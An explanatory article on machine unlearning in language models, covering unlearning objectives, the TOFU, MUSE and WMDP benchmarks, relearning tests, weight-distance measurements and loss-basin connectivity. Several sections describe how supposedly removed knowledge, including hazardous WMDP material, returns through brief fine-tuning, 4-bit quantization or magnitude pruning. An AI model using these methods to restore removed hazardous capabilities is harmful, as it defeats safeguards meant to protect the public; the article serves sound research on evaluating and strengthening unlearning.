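# Can small fine-tuning updates erase knowledge that pretraining has distributed across a language model?

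## What is the argument, and how can it be tested?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge but keeps its other abilities. In a large language model, a program that predicts text one piece at a time, this usually means changing the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the program's output. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, which starts from random values and adjusts them on trillions of words of text. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further on far fewer examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Both stages use gradient descent, in which a computer works out which way a tiny change to each weight would reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the examples. The computer then changes all the weights slightly in those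 directions and repeats the process.

Demand for unlearning comes partly from privacy law and copyright suits, and partly from fear that models will help people build weapons. The sure way to remove what a model learned from a text is to retrain it from scratch without that text, but this is too expensive to be practical, as Lee, Huang and colleagues point out in *MUSE* (2024). Unlearning methods instead use a short round of fine-tuning to approximate a model trained without the text, called an oracle model, which serves as the standard of comparison. They use a forget set, the examples whose content the model should lose, and usually a retain set, examples on which its performance should hold up. The unlearning update is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it.

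### Four unlearning objectives

Unlearning methods differ mainly in the quantity that gradient descent minimizes. In the formulas below, θ denotes the current weights and θ₀ the original ones, $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that the forget set's answers become less probable:

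$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This quantity has no lower limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed for a simple classifier that the gradient stays the same size even on examples the model has already unlearned. In language models, they found that general usefulness fell quickly towards zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse.

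Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set, with α setting how much that part counts:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares each answer's probability with its probability under the original model, and pushes less and less as the ratio falls:

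$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO weakens the gradient-ascent update as the answer becomes less probable. If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, the NPO gradient on an example is the gradient-ascent gradient times $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the answer's probability approaches 0. The decline can be gradual. At β = 0.1, the value in the MUSE experiments, the factor reaches one half only when the answer is about 59,000 times less probable than it was at the start. Researchers usually add a retain term to NPO as well.

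Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the activations, the intermediate numbers that a layer of the model computes on its way to an output. It drives a chosen layer's activations $h$ on forget text towards a meaningless fixed vector (a random direction $u$ scaled by $c$) and holds the activations on retain text where they were, in the form that *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\left\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|^2$$

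The method changes only the weights of that layer and the two before it (*TULIP*, 2026). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier version, CUT, which steered along a less arbitrary direction, the difference between the activations for "you are a novice" and "you are an expert" in a hazardous field.

All of these objectives score outputs or activations, and none includes a term for what the weights still store. An update that only keeps a stored fact from reaching the output can therefore score as well as one that erases the fact from the weights.

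### The argument and its three strengths

Researchers have found over and over that a little further fine-tuning brings supposedly unlearned knowledge back. One explanation treats this as a consequence of how pretraining stores knowledge and how little fine-tuning changes. It has four premises:

1. Unlearning moves the weights only a short distance.
2. After the move, the model is still in the pretrained basin, the connected region of weight space in which the loss on ordinary text stays low.
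3. Pretraining stores facts redundantly, so that several separate components can each produce the same fact, and in superposition, so that many facts overlap in the same weights.
4. A short move inside the basin cannot destroy knowledge stored that way.

Weight space has one dimension for every weight, so a whole model is a single point in it, and distance means ordinary straight-line distance. Researchers can check premises 1 to 3 by measuring real models. The argument depends most on premise 4, which does not follow from the others. Redundancy means that erasing a fact requires changes in several places, and superposition means that each change is liable to damage other facts. Together they make erasure look difficult, but they don't rule out a short update that achieves it.

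Most published work makes only parts of the argument. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, says that "true removal often requires modifying all parameters", which is hard to scale and may make the model less useful. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) proposed that unlearned models have simply not moved far enough, but Chen, Hsieh and colleagues dispute this in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026). On shared storage, Maini, Feng and colleagues found in *TOFU* (2024) that their methods damaged knowledge close to the forget set more than knowledge further away, and concluded that "the learning and unlearning processes are entangled". Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), attributes the problem to the training signal instead, because updates computed from output-level gradients "remain coupled to behavioral suppression rather than representational removal". If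 so, a short update might be enough with a better signal.

The conclusion also comes in three strengths, which are easy to confuse. The impossibility claim is that no short update erases pretrained knowledge, and a single counterexample would refute it. The damage claim accepts that erasing updates exist but holds that they destroy too much else to be worth using. The tendency claim, the weakest, is that short, harmless, erasing updates may well exist, but gradient descent on the usual objectives seldom finds one. A long run of failed methods is direct evidence only for the tendency claim. It is weak evidence for impossibility, just as a long run of failed proofs is weak evidence that a theorem is false.

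Some people who have documented the failures reject the claim that removal is impossible. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Fabien Roger, a co-author of the experiment described below, asks whether it is impossible and answers "I don't think so". Roger's suggestions include training on well-made false facts, so that the model cannot tell true from invented, and using a better understanding of the model's internals to reverse memorization. Roger tested a simple version of the false-facts idea, and it did not work. Formal limits on unlearning exist, but the lower bound in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) applies to procedures that use only the forget set. These procedures are limited by missing information about the retained data, which is a different problem from making only a small change to the weights.

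### Benchmarks, and where their knowledge comes from

Three public benchmarks supply most of the evidence. TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs written by GPT-4, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (1%, 5% or 10%) and remember the rest. Because the authors never existed, pretraining doesn't teach a model about them, so the experimenters first had to add the facts by fine-tuning, which took five passes through the data. For Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, this raised the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

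MUSE looks more natural, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter books in the other. The news forget set alone has 0.8 million tokens (word pieces), compared with 0.15 million for TOFU. MUSE tests six things, including whether the model still recites the text, whether it still answers questions about it, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data. The texts are real, but fine-tuning puts them into the model here too. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose one base model older than the news articles and another whose pretraining data did not include the Harry Potter books.

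The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of expert-written multiple-choice questions that border on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Ordinary models can already answer many of them. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, while the set in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) has about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

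Because the facts in TOFU are invented and taught by fine-tuning, making an oracle model takes little compute. Experimenters just repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set. An oracle for WMDP would take far more. But the argument is about knowledge that pretraining has distributed through the weights, and a few passes over a few thousand sentences may leave something much shallower. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) suggests more generally that how knowledge is encoded in the training data may significantly affect how hard it is to unlearn. TOFU results are therefore only indirect evidence about the argument. If fine-tuned facts are easier to erase, a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on pretrained ones, but success on TOFU doesn't show that a method can erase pretrained knowledge.

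### Suppression, removal and the relearning test

A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge was suppressed or that it was removed. If it was suppressed, the model no longer shows it, but the weights still hold enough of it that little training is needed to bring it back. Removal means the weights no longer hold the knowledge, and the model needs as much training to regain it as a model that never had it. We can't tell which has happened from outputs alone. Even a model trained to copy an oracle's outputs exactly (oracle matching) might still carry the knowledge in its weights.

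The relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how much of the lost knowledge returns. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reports a similar effect outside unlearning: a model that had been trained to behave safely and then lost that behaviour regained it faster than it had first acquired it.

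A relearning test can mislead because fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts. If the relearning data contain the forgotten facts, or others from which they could be guessed, even a model that had truly lost them might recover them. Counting the training steps to recovery doesn't help much unless we know how many steps a model without the facts would need.

Deeb and Roger found a way round this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They also gave removal a stricter definition. Take a question with an unguessable answer, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $Y$ be the answer, θ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when the mutual information between the last two quantities that matter is zero:

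$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

Under this definition, knowledge is erased if the unlearned weights would have been the same had the answer been different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition covers cases that a quiz would miss. For example, a model that reliably gave the opposite of every true answer would fail the quiz, but anyone who noticed could recover the true answers by reversing the model's.

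Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so they built a test to stand in for it. They collected facts that do not help one guess each other, unlearned all of them, and split them at random into a part T for an attacker to see and a part V for evaluation. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T. Nothing in T gives away the answers in V, so if accuracy on V comes back, the answers must have been in the weights. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, and each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for evaluation. Three of the four datasets covered pretrained knowledge: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP stripped of overlapping questions. They unlearned with GradDiff, with RMU and by training on wrong answers, and counted only runs in which accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Their measure was

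$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on V, unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V, original model after retraining on T}}$$

For pretrained knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates recovery, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, an 88% recovery rate would mean that about four fifths of the knowledge above guessing level had come back, so most of it would not have been removed.

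In the same experiments, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still restored most of the forgotten years. This was often true even when they dropped the retain term. So the need to protect other abilities does not explain why the facts survived in these runs.

A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not expose V. To test this, the pair taught a model random birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by updating only the second half, so they knew the facts were still present. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining.

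### What has changed since 2024

The fourth dataset, random birthdays for random names, needed a correction. In the first version, some names appeared twice with different dates, and the results seemed to show that fine-tuned facts could be recovered like the others. After a reviewer spotted the problem, Roger's post reported that the birthdays could no longer be recovered with clean data. The revised paper puts the recovery rate below 35% for GradDiff and for wrong-answer training, which is close to the 31.2% accuracy that a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at best after the same retraining. RMU still left most of the birthdays recoverable. Ordinary fine-tuning does seem to have removed something in this dataset.

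The reason it worked is less clear. A commenter on the post suggested that random dates are unconnected, so the model memorizes, and can lose, each one separately. A reply objected that the exact years of historical events look just as unconnected, and those did come back. The likelier cause is therefore that fine-tuning is shallow, though the evidence comes from a single dataset.

TOFU shows that fine-tuned facts are not always easy to erase. Chen and colleagues ran relearning tests on models with one and three billion weights. To address the confound in another way, they ran the same tests on an oracle model, which should also learn the facts if the relearning data teach them anew, but it hardly learned them. On the smaller model, their measure of how much of the forgotten answers one can still extract (from 0 to 1) was as follows, averaged over the three forget-set sizes.

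| Model | Before relearning | After relearning on retain data only | After relearning on forget and retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| GradDiff | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

The middle column is more informative because the scores rose even though those data contain none of the forgotten authors. On the larger model, however, NPO's score rose only from 0.082 to 0.108 under the same treatment. Recovery may also reflect more than retained knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) separates relearning data on the same authors from data that only share the sentence pattern of the forgotten questions, and names syntax as the hidden driver of unlearning failures. If that is right, relearning partly restores a model's readiness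 to answer questions of a certain form. The model must still hold the facts to answer correctly, but two models with the same amount of knowledge could then recover at different speeds.

### Restoration tests on internal representations

A second kind of evidence comes from changing a model's activations while leaving its weights alone. In *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of mostly zero features, to find the features that respond to one class of picture, such as birds. They then shifted those features in the unlearned model in the direction of their original values, but ten times as far as needed to match them. If the classifier started recognising birds again, they counted the knowledge as suppressed. With several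 methods, accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100%.

The test has its own confound, because the restored values come from the original model and may contain the answer. In Jang and colleagues' control, a classifier that started from the same pretrained checkpoint but never saw a labelled bird in fine-tuning also went from 0% to 99.6%. They take this to mean that features from pretraining survive retraining, which is plausible, since the pretraining images were broad. It could equally mean that the transplant would make almost any related model predict "bird". A method that resets whole layers stayed at 0%, which is consistent with removal, though layers rebuilt from scratch might also be unable to use the transplanted features.

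Failing to find knowledge inside a model also doesn't prove that it is gone. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off the activations, on their CUT models. The probes did barely better than guessing, and the group concluded that the method did more than hide the knowledge. Deeb and Roger later retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that the same group had released and recovered most of the lost accuracy. A probe detects only what the activations express on a given prompt, and the weights can hold a fact without expressing it there.

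Other researchers try to inspect the weights themselves. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues project parts of the weights onto the model's vocabulary to find vectors that encode a particular concept, so they can check whether unlearning has changed them. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* reads directly from the weights which concepts they encode before and after unlearning, but only in a two-layer network, because nobody can yet read a large model this way.

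## How far do unlearning updates move the weights?

Anyone with the weights from before unlearning (θ₀) and after it (θ) can test premise 1, that the unlearning update is short. The update is δ = θ − θ₀, with one entry $\delta_i$ for each of the model's $N$ weights.

### Distance, relative distance and per-weight change

Weight distance is the straight-line length of the update. Relative distance divides it by the length, or norm, of the original weight vector. Per-weight change spreads it evenly over all the weights:

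$$\text{distance}=\|\delta\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\qquad \text{relative distance}=\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|\theta_0\|}\qquad \text{per-weight change}=\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sqrt N}$$

For the same change per weight, weight distance is greater in larger models. Moving every weight by 0.00002 gives a distance of 0.7 in a model with 1.2 billion weights and 2.4 in one with 14 billion. Relative distance adjusts for model size, but the largest matrices dominate it, so a drastic change to a small layer barely affects it. Per-weight change is an average, so it doesn't show whether the change is concentrated in a few matrices. When Chen and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, the weights moved a distance of 4.7, or about 0.00006 per weight. But they targeted only three matrices, where the average change was about six times larger.

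All three measures ignore the update's direction, which greatly affects how much accuracy the model loses. Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-14B's weights by 404 with random noise, and the model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. RMU moved the same model's weights by 26 and lowered its accuracy to 47.9%.

### Measured distances

On TOFU, the same group measured the updates of four common methods on Llama 3.2 models with about one billion and three billion weights. They also tried an existing method and their own, Forget-Retain Pruning, which both unlearn by pruning (setting selected weights to zero). The figures below are averages over the three forget-set sizes.

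| Update | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| GradDiff | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 1.49 |
| Selective pruning | 121 | 192 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, two settings | 81 and 112 | 162 and 182 |
| Oracle, never trained on the forget set | 3.0 | 5.0 |

(For NPO and RMU on the 3B model, the separate results for each forget-set size average about 1.9 and 2.1, not 1.5. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.)

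Whether 0.9 is a short distance depends on the norm of the whole weight vector, and one of the pruning experiments gives a lower limit for that norm. Setting a weight to zero moves it by its own size, and zeroing the largest 3% of weights in the 1B model's MLP layers, which hold most of its weights, moved the model by 236. The full vector is at least that long, so each of the four fine-tuning updates is less than 0.4% of its length. The true share is probably smaller. If the MLP weights follow a bell curve, the largest 3% account for about a fifth of the sum of squares. The norm of the MLP layers alone would then be near 540, and the updates would be between 0.1% and 0.2% of it. A typical weight would be about 0.02 in size, and unlearning would have changed it by about a thousandth of that.

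Some kinds of fine-tuning move the weights further. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured relative distances for several stages of training in publicly released models. Two long stretches of pretraining moved the weights by 37–38% of their norm, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, moved them by 15–16%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which NPO derives, moved them by 0.01–0.1%. Unlearning updates on TOFU are therefore closer in size to DPO than to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

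An update of that size can still change a model's behaviour sharply. Shiromani compared each update's effect on the model's next-word predictions with that of random updates of the same length. The released DPO updates had 378 to 22,570 times the effect of random ones, while the ratio for the pretraining stretches was close to 1. So a short unlearning update may change the output a lot, and we can't tell from its length whether it has changed what the weights store.

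Some unlearning runs move the weights much further. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO each moved the weights by 26 to 28, and the model's MMLU score dropped from 58.6% to about 25%, the level of guessing. On Qwen2.5-14B, gradient ascent moved the weights by 289 and GradDiff by 507. Chen and colleagues classed all five runs as degenerate. Premise 1 is accurate for the usual settings on TOFU, but experimenters can choose other settings.

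### Why the updates are short

Researchers keep unlearning updates small mainly to avoid ruining the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The MUSE experiments used a peak rate of 0.00001, and the TOFU experiments used the same rate or lower. Llama 3 8B's developers pretrained it at 0.0003, thirty times the MUSE rate.

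Retain-set terms can also limit how far the weights move, because they penalize any movement that harms performance on the retain set. On TOFU, GradDiff's updates were about a third shorter than those of gradient ascent, which has no such term. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, GradDiff moved the weights further than gradient ascent did.

The learning rate and the number of steps together put a ceiling on the distance. Most language-model training uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales each weight's gradient before applying it:

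$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate, $\hat m_i$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v_i$ is a running average of the gradient's square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, the fraction is about 1 in size. If it keeps changing sign, the fraction is smaller. Each step therefore moves a weight by at most about η. (A sudden large gradient after many tiny ones can briefly exceed this.) After $T$ steps, no weight has moved much more than $\eta T$, and over $N$ weights this gives

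$$\|\delta\|\lesssim \eta\,T\sqrt N$$

Chen and colleagues ran the standard methods with the default settings of a toolkit that Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, introduced. A sample configuration for the toolkit has a learning rate of 0.00001 and ten passes through the data. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions. At 32 questions per step, the batch size that Chen and colleagues give for a relearning run, ten passes take 125 steps. For the 1B model the ceiling is then

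$$10^{-5}\times 125\times\sqrt{1.24\times10^{9}}\approx 44$$

The measured distances on this forget set range from 0.77 for GradDiff to 1.31 for gradient ascent, between a sixtieth and a thirtieth of the ceiling. After 125 steps, the average weight was only about two to four steps from its starting value.

Most of the movement must therefore have cancelled out or never happened. Different batches of examples push a weight in different directions, and if the directions were random, distance would grow with $\sqrt T$ instead of $T$. The measurements roughly fit this. Going from 40 forget questions to 400 means ten times as many steps, which would multiply the distance by $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The measured distance for gradient ascent rose from 0.36 to 1.31, a factor of 3.6.

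Preference training shows a similar gap between how far the weights could move and how far they do. Shiromani reran the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B for 2,955 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0000025 and then declined steadily. On that schedule, a weight could have moved about 0.0037 in total, or 18% of its size if a typical weight is again about 0.02, but the model's weights moved by 0.086%.

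Rounding may also erase some updates. Many training runs use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, so the gaps between neighbouring values widen as numbers get larger. In this format, an update of 0.00001 cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004, as *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains for models that control robots. Keeping a second copy of the weights in 32 bits lets small updates add up until the 16-bit value changes. Without that copy, they are lost for good, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). In Shiromani's tests at two low learning rates, the same recipe moved a model 1.5 to 14 times further with the 32-bit copy than without it. If an unlearning run lacks that copy, the short distance its weights move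 is partly due to rounding.

### Reversing unlearning by rounding

Short updates have a practical weakness, which Zhang and colleagues discovered in 2024. Developers often quantize a model before releasing it, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values so that it needs less memory. The simplest method divides the largest weight in a group by a power of two to get a step size $s$, and then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of $s$:

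$$Q(w)=s\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}}$$

where $b$ is the number of bits per weight. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.08. With 4 bits the step is 0.08/8 = 0.01. A weight of 0.02300 rounds to 0.02. If unlearning has raised it to 0.02302, it still rounds to 0.02, and the change is gone. Only a weight that happens to lie within 0.00002 of a rounding boundary would end up different, which is about one in 500.

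Zhang and colleagues applied gradient ascent and NPO to MUSE, with and without retain terms. The models unlearned with retain terms kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but 4-bit quantization raised that to 83%. One model's score for reciting Harry Potter text fell from 99.8 to 13.0 after unlearning, then rose to 75.6 after quantization. Two more sophisticated quantization methods gave similar results. Models retrained without the forget set showed no such jump, so quantization does not raise these scores by itself.

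Rounding did not reverse the forgetting caused by gradient ascent without a retain term, but only because that method had ruined the model, which scored zero on everything before and after rounding. NPO without a retain term had also reduced a model's score on the retained news articles to zero, but rounding brought it back up to 27.9, so rounding reversed some of the collateral damage as well as the forgetting.

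The forgetting mostly held at 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the finer steps, and *QUAIL* (2026) similarly explains the 4-bit failure by both versions of a weight falling into the same rounding bucket. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the example above the 8-bit step is 0.000625, and about 97% of the weights would still round to the same value as before. The few weights that cross a boundary jump by a whole step. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, those jumps make up on average for the changes lost to rounding, at both 4 and 8 bits.

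Rounding may act as noise. At 4 bits it shifts a weight by up to 0.005, which is 250 times the size of the unlearning change and might be enough to undo a fragile suppression of the knowledge. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) treats both quantization and relearning as disturbances of the weights that can undo unlearning. Alternatively, most of the changes may be to very small weights. With a step of 0.01, every weight between −0.005 and 0.005 rounds to zero, which removes all the changes to those weights.

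### Reversing unlearning by pruning

Some evidence for the second possibility comes from a course project that a newcomer to AI safety research posted on an online forum in 2026. It repeated the quantization test on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B. The project has had no formal review, and it describes TOFU as having 450 invented authors, while the published benchmark has 200. It measured the average probability that the model assigned to correct answers about the authors it was meant to forget. This was 0.992 before unlearning and 0.104 for an oracle. GradDiff lowered it to 0.028, 8-bit quantization left it at 0.033, and 4-bit quantization raised it to 0.672. RMU gave almost the same pattern. With SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO whose weight changes were at least twice as large, 4-bit quantization raised the probability only from 0.088 to 0.210.

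The project also tested magnitude pruning, which compresses a model by setting its smallest weights to zero. Unlike the pruning methods in the table above, it removes weights regardless of what they do. Zeroing the smallest 10% of weights raised GradDiff's figure to 0.187, and zeroing 20% raised it to 0.979, almost the level before unlearning. At 30%, all three methods were above 0.93. In one group of MLP matrices, 76% of the weights that GradDiff had changed most were among the smallest 10%, so pruning deleted weights responsible for the unlearning.

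The 16-bit format could explain why the changes are concentrated in the smallest weights. At a learning rate of 0.00001, training without a 32-bit copy of the weights can change only those below roughly 0.003 to 0.005 in magnitude. If a typical weight is about 0.02, these are the smallest 10–20%, and pruning at 20% would remove nearly all of them. This conjecture would be easy to test by repeating the unlearning with a 32-bit copy and pruning again.

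### Methods that withstand rounding

Later work has made the 2024 result look less general. Dorna and colleagues quantized models from a pool of about 400 unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits and checked whether different measures showed the knowledge returning. On their scale, 1 means quantization did not bring the knowledge back. Measures based on the text a model produces scored mostly above 0.9, but the probability of the correct answer scored 0.60, and tests for whether an example was in the training data scored between 0.48 and 0.61. The forum project relied on answer probability, one of the more sensitive measures, so its numbers may overstate how much knowledge a user would see return.

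Larger updates also survive quantization better. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With NPO and a retain term, this lowered the quantized model's score for reciting Harry Potter from 66 to 0. It also worked with GradDiff, but it cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

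Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, froze the original weights, trained a small set of additional matrices, and then added these to the weights. This allowed learning rates of 0.0001 and above, and the model retained almost none of the text or knowledge from the Harry Potter books after 4-bit rounding. Unlearning by two other new methods also largely survives 4-bit rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of unlearned knowledge on MUSE or WMDP. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), one MUSE score rose by 9.4 points after quantization, but every score stayed below a retrained model's score or within about a point of it.

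Surviving quantization does not prove that knowledge has been removed. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues unlearned a set of unusual pictures from small image classifiers. Quantizing the networks did not change their accuracy on the forgotten pictures until the precision got close to 8 bits, when the networks stopped working altogether. Yet fine-tuning some of the same networks on only the retained pictures raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from about 50% to nearly 100%.

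Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that language models are vulnerable to rounding because they have so many more weights, each of which therefore changes very little. But with Adam, adding weights to a model doesn't shrink each weight's update. The length of training may matter more. Their unlearning runs went through the data 100 times, or about 39,000 steps at 128 pictures per step, compared with about 125 steps in the TOFU example at the same learning rate. Moving the weights further may or may not also make forgetting last under relearning.

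When rounding or pruning an unlearned model's weights brings knowledge back, this is unusually clear evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than erased. Unlike relearning, simple rounding and magnitude pruning use no data, so the answers must already have been in the weights. The unlearning updates in these cases were small and left the knowledge in place.

On TOFU, a small change to the weights can be enough to reach a model without the forgotten facts. The oracle models, which never learned those facts, lie only 2.8 to 3.3 from the original 1B model in weight space, at most 1.4% of its norm. Even smaller changes may be enough, because the oracle need not be the nearest such model. This comparison isn't available for facts learned in pretraining, because the oracle would come from a separate pretraining run, and two such runs can end far apart for reasons unrelated to the missing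 facts.

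## Do unlearned models stay in the same loss basin as the original?

According to premise 2, the unlearned model is still in the pretrained basin. Researchers usually check whether two models share a basin by drawing a straight line between them in weight space and measuring the loss of the models along it. If θ₀ is the original model and θᵤ the unlearned one, the model a fraction $t$ of the way along the line is

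$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_u,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

At $t=0.5$, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. The loss barrier is the most by which the loss on the line exceeds a blend of the losses at its two ends:

$$B=\max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L(\theta(t))-\big((1-t)\,L(\theta_0)+t\,L(\theta_u)\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on a chosen dataset. If $B$ is close to zero, the two models are linearly mode connected. Some researchers instead measure the barrier from the loss of the worse model, which gives smaller values. For example, if the two models have losses of 2 and 4 and the midpoint between them has a loss of 3.5, the formula above gives a barrier of 0.5, even though the midpoint has a lower loss than the worse model.

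Two models can have no loss barrier between them and still not share a basin. If the loss climbs steadily from 2 at the first model to 10 at the second, the barrier is zero, but the second model has left the low-loss region. The unlearning runs that moved Zephyr-7B by 26 to 28 and cut its MMLU score to guessing level ended outside the basin, regardless of the loss along the way. Premise 2 therefore requires the unlearned model to have a low loss, in addition to a low barrier between the two models.

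For short updates, premise 1 already limits the barrier. The loss can rise above the blend only where its curve bends downwards, as at the top of a hill. If κ is the strongest downward curvature anywhere on the line and $d$ is the weight distance, then

$$B\le\frac{\kappa\,d^2}{8}$$

so halving the distance cuts the ceiling to a quarter. With equal curvature, the ceiling for a TOFU update of length 0.9 is about 800 times lower than for an update of length 26. We don't know the curvature along real unlearning updates, however, and training favours directions in which the loss changes unusually fast.

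### From random seeds to shared mechanisms

The test comes from research on how much chance affects training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of each of several untrained image classifiers. They trained both copies on the same pictures, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. They tested 30 models with weights evenly spaced along the straight line between those of the two trained copies. For all but the smallest network, error rose to the level of random guessing partway along the line.

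The barriers disappeared when the network trained for a while before it was copied. This took 3% of training for a small network and about 20% for a larger one. So the early part of training determines which basin a network ends up in. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) found that even extremely small disturbances early in training send otherwise identical runs to different solutions, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on.

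Fine-tuning starts long after this phase, so we would expect two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model to stay in the same basin. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found this in image classifiers fine-tuned on photographs, sketches and chest X-rays. Two runs from the same pretrained weights generally had no loss barrier between them, unlike two runs from the same random weights. The pretrained pair's final weights were also closer together, 193 apart on photographs compared with 815 for the other pair.

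Language models don't always follow this pattern. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on three text-classification tasks. Their runs on each task differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of a new output layer. Some pairs of models had large barriers between them, and the models fell into clusters. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, models in one cluster relied on shared words regardless of their order, while those in the other used syntax. Starting from the same pretrained model therefore doesn't guarantee ending in the same basin. These runs were much longer than typical unlearning runs, though. One of the tasks has 400,000 pairs of questions, while TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions.

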